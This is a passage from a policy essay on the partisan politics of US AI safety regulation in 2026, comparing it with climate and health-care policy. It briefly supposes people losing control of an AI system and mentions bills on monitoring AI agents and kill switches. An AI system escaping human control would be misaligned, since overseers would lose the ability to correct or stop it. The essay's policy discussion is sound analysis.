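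Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. California Insider reported that Sanders called it "good news" that Trump had acknowledged a real threat, but said the order did almost nothing to protect people.

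The White House issued a second order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, the day Trump and the technology executives signed their joint statement. According to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump's orders show that a president's party does not fully determine his AI policy. He had canceled Biden's testing rules, but once advanced models became a threat to software security, he asked companies for something similar. Still, he made voluntary what Biden had required, and a Democratic president could make it mandatory again in 2029. With each reversal, officials have to write new procedures and companies have to learn them. A company that dislikes a rule may also do the minimum and wait for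 the next election.

### Experts, other countries and the states

Testing can prevent harm only if people trust the testers enough to act on the results. The COVID-19 pandemic shows how quickly trust can become partisan. Pew found in April 2020 that 85% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. By late 2023, after long fights over masks, vaccines and closed schools, those figures had fallen to 61% for Republicans and 86% for Democrats.

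The same could happen to AI testers. Republicans might ignore a warning from an office they associate with Biden, while Democrats might not believe an office under Trump when it calls a model safe. Secrecy makes this distrust worse. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check how the government planned to judge a model.

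Foreign governments also have to decide how far to trust American promises. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, so Democrats would again need 11 Republicans. A president can make a weaker agreement alone, but the next president can abandon it. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, the United States, China and other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vance gave his speech, the United States declined to sign the joint statement. The treaty with China that Sanders wants would probably need inspections for many years. Chinese leaders would have little reason to slow their companies if they expected the United States to withdraw after the next election.

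The strongest US rules for advanced models come from California, New York and Illinois, which Democrats govern. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent safety audits, and California will soon certify outside evaluators, Trahan writes. The Republican bills in Utah and Florida failed. The Trump administration has joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Companies therefore face different rules in different states and cannot be sure which rules will survive.

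This harm is smaller for AI than for many other issues because companies usually release the same model everywhere. When California makes a developer think harder about safety, a Texan gets some of the benefit. Trahan adds that California's law has been in force since January and that many of the world's top AI companies are still there. That is a fair reply to predictions that companies would leave, although less than a year is a short trial and the law mostly requires disclosure.

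### How climate policy became partisan

Climate change was once an issue for both parties too. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised during his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect." He signed the United Nations climate convention in June 1992, and the Senate approved it within four months. In a 1997 Gallup poll, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

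Climate legislation became much harder to pass. In 2009 the House passed a bill to limit carbon emissions with tradable permits, by 219–212 and with only eight Republicans in favor, and the Senate never voted on it. The idea had Republican origins, and George H. W. Bush had signed a law in 1990 that used tradable permits against acid rain, but this did not win over the party. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a conservative South Carolina congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, got only 29% of the vote in his primary runoff. He had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout. Still, few of his Republican colleagues were willing to propose a carbon tax after his defeat.

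Treaties did no better. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate. Trump took the United States out in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and a second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Early agreement between the parties had kept the country in the 1992 convention for more than 30 years, but that month Trump announced that he would leave it too.

Some climate measures passed after the parties split. In December 2020 Trump signed a plan to cut hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, as part of a large spending bill. The plan's lead sponsors were Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, and John Kennedy, the Republican who later proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. In 2022 the Senate approved a treaty on the same gases 69–27, with 21 Republicans in favor. American chemical companies supported both measures because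 they had already invested in substitutes.

AI safety should be easier to keep bipartisan than climate change was. Limits on carbon can raise the price of driving and heating for almost everyone, while a law requiring AI testing would apply to a handful of companies. Oil and coal companies mostly fought climate laws, but some leading AI developers have asked for rules. Damage from an AI system can also be sudden and easy to trace to one company, so it could change minds faster than gradual warming has.

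Delay is a bigger problem for AI than for climate change. A climate law passed ten years late can still prevent some warming, but an AI testing law passed after people have lost control of a system might prevent nothing. The nearly equal levels of worry about AI among Democrats and Republicans in 2025 offer advocates little reassurance, because the parties were just as close on global warming in 1997.

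### The case for letting one party own the issue

Bipartisan cooperation in 2023 and 2024 produced no binding rules for AI companies. A party that owns an issue has more reason to spend time on it. Regulating AI will be a big priority for the new Congress, according to *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). Control of the committees also lets Democrats schedule hearings and compel executives to testify, Claims Journal reports. Democratic control could even help Republicans who want safety rules. Hawley's testing bill sat without a hearing in a committee chaired by another Republican, and a Democrat will chair that committee from January.

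Having power has already made Democrats more ambitious. Trahan writes that requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act were once the best she could hope for and are now "table stakes." Her updated version would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies, make developers report near misses, and let the government pause a model if its developer had not dealt with catastrophic risk. These additions would make the law much stronger, but each could lose Republican votes, possibly including that of her cosponsor, Jay Obernolte.

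The record of other issues does not clearly favor either approach.

| Measure | Support | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty to protect the ozone layer, 1988 | Senate vote of 83–0 | Still in force |
| Data privacy bill, 2022 | House committee vote of 53–2 | No floor vote |
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | No Republican votes on final passage | Still in force after repeal attempts |
| Clean energy tax credits, 2022 | No Republican votes | Republicans ended or cut many of them in 2025 |

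The privacy bill is the best example of shallow agreement. Members of both parties had wanted a national law for years but could not agree on whether it should override stronger state laws, especially California's. AI bills face the same dispute over preemption. The ozone treaty shows that agreement can also be deep. The evidence of damage was clear by 1988, and chemical companies were developing replacements for the gases that caused it.

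The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, is the strongest evidence for one party acting alone. Republicans campaigned against it for years and won control of Congress and the White House in 2016. But their main attempt to repeal it failed in the Senate in July 2017 by 49–51, with three Republicans voting no. By then about 20 million people had gained insurance, and senators could expect complaints from anyone who lost it.

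The law also made it risky for Republicans to say nothing about people with preexisting conditions. In 2018 Hawley, then Missouri's attorney general, was running for the Senate while supporting a lawsuit to strike down the whole law. He made an advertisement about his son's chronic disease in which he promised to make insurers cover preexisting conditions. Voters associated the issue with Democrats, and Hawley competed with them by adopting the most popular part of their position.

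An AI testing law would be easier to repeal than a law that provides health insurance, because few voters would notice that it was gone. Even benefits that voters do receive can be cut, as Congress did with the clean energy credits, which had helped many Republican districts. Still, repealing a testing law would take a new act of Congress, which a minority of senators could filibuster, so it would be much better protected than Biden's order was. A hostile president could leave the testing office understaffed without repealing the law, so the law would need to give companies duties that don't depend on one agency's willingness to act.

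A party's ownership of an issue seems to help when the other party competes for the same goal, as Hawley did, and to hurt when the other party rejects the goal, as many Republicans did on climate. Polls suggest that Republicans could gain by competing on AI safety, since most of their voters want rules. Timing is a larger problem for Democrats, who could pass a strong law alone in 2029 at the earliest and need Republicans for anything before that. Campaigning on AI for two years might win them the presidency but leave the country without a law in the meantime.

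### Remedies

Most proposals for keeping AI safety bipartisan start with the choice of messenger. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Giella that both parties need to work together. In Ma and Miles's trade experiment, support from both parties did not win voters over, but opposition from their own party put many of them off. A Republican cosponsor may therefore help most by preventing united Republican opposition. The best messengers are probably Republicans who can survive a primary after defying Trump, as Doug Fiefia did in Utah.

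**Security and family.** In July 2017 House Republicans tried to remove a requirement for the Pentagon to study how climate change affected the military. They failed because 46 Republicans voted with the Democrats, more than the 30 needed to override a veto in 2027. An appeal to national security can move Republicans, although this vote was only about a study. On AI, opponents can also reply that safety rules would let China win. Appeals to parents have worked well with Republican state legislators, but they tend to produce laws about chatbots and children. Advocates who use them need to keep the requirement for a safety plan for the most advanced models in the bill, as Fiefia tried to do.

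**Distance from partisan donors.** In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, accusations of bias weakened ChatGPT's arguments. If they weaken AI safety groups' arguments too, the groups have a good reason to seek conservative donors and disclose their funding sources. Public First already backs candidates in both parties. But one couple has supplied so much of the field's funding that few groups could afford to turn down their money. Opponents can also find other grounds for suspicion, as they did with Humans First.

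Some advocates would also avoid campaigns against biased algorithms, which many Republicans associate with the left. That might reassure a few senators, but it would offend civil rights groups that have helped pass state laws, and it would suggest that AI discrimination doesn't matter.

The best evidence that narrow bills can pass comes from climate policy, where cuts to hydrofluorocarbons became law under Trump when larger plans had no chance. Several AI bills are similarly narrow. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the New York Republican Mike Lawler and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have NIST develop standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. But a narrow bill can still fail, as Kennedy's did, or focus on the wrong thing. Bill Gates told NBC that the debate over kill switches showed "how nontechnical various people are," and he preferred mandatory monitoring.

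A narrow law can also reduce the pressure on Congress to pass a better one. Democrats could reduce that risk by starting with something the Trump administration already does. The June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model, and a short bill could make that review mandatory for the few developers of the most advanced systems. Sanders would probably think the bill too weak, and Sacks would object to the delay. But Republicans would find it harder to call the idea Democratic, and if Trump opposed the bill, he would have to explain why companies should be free to refuse a test he had requested.
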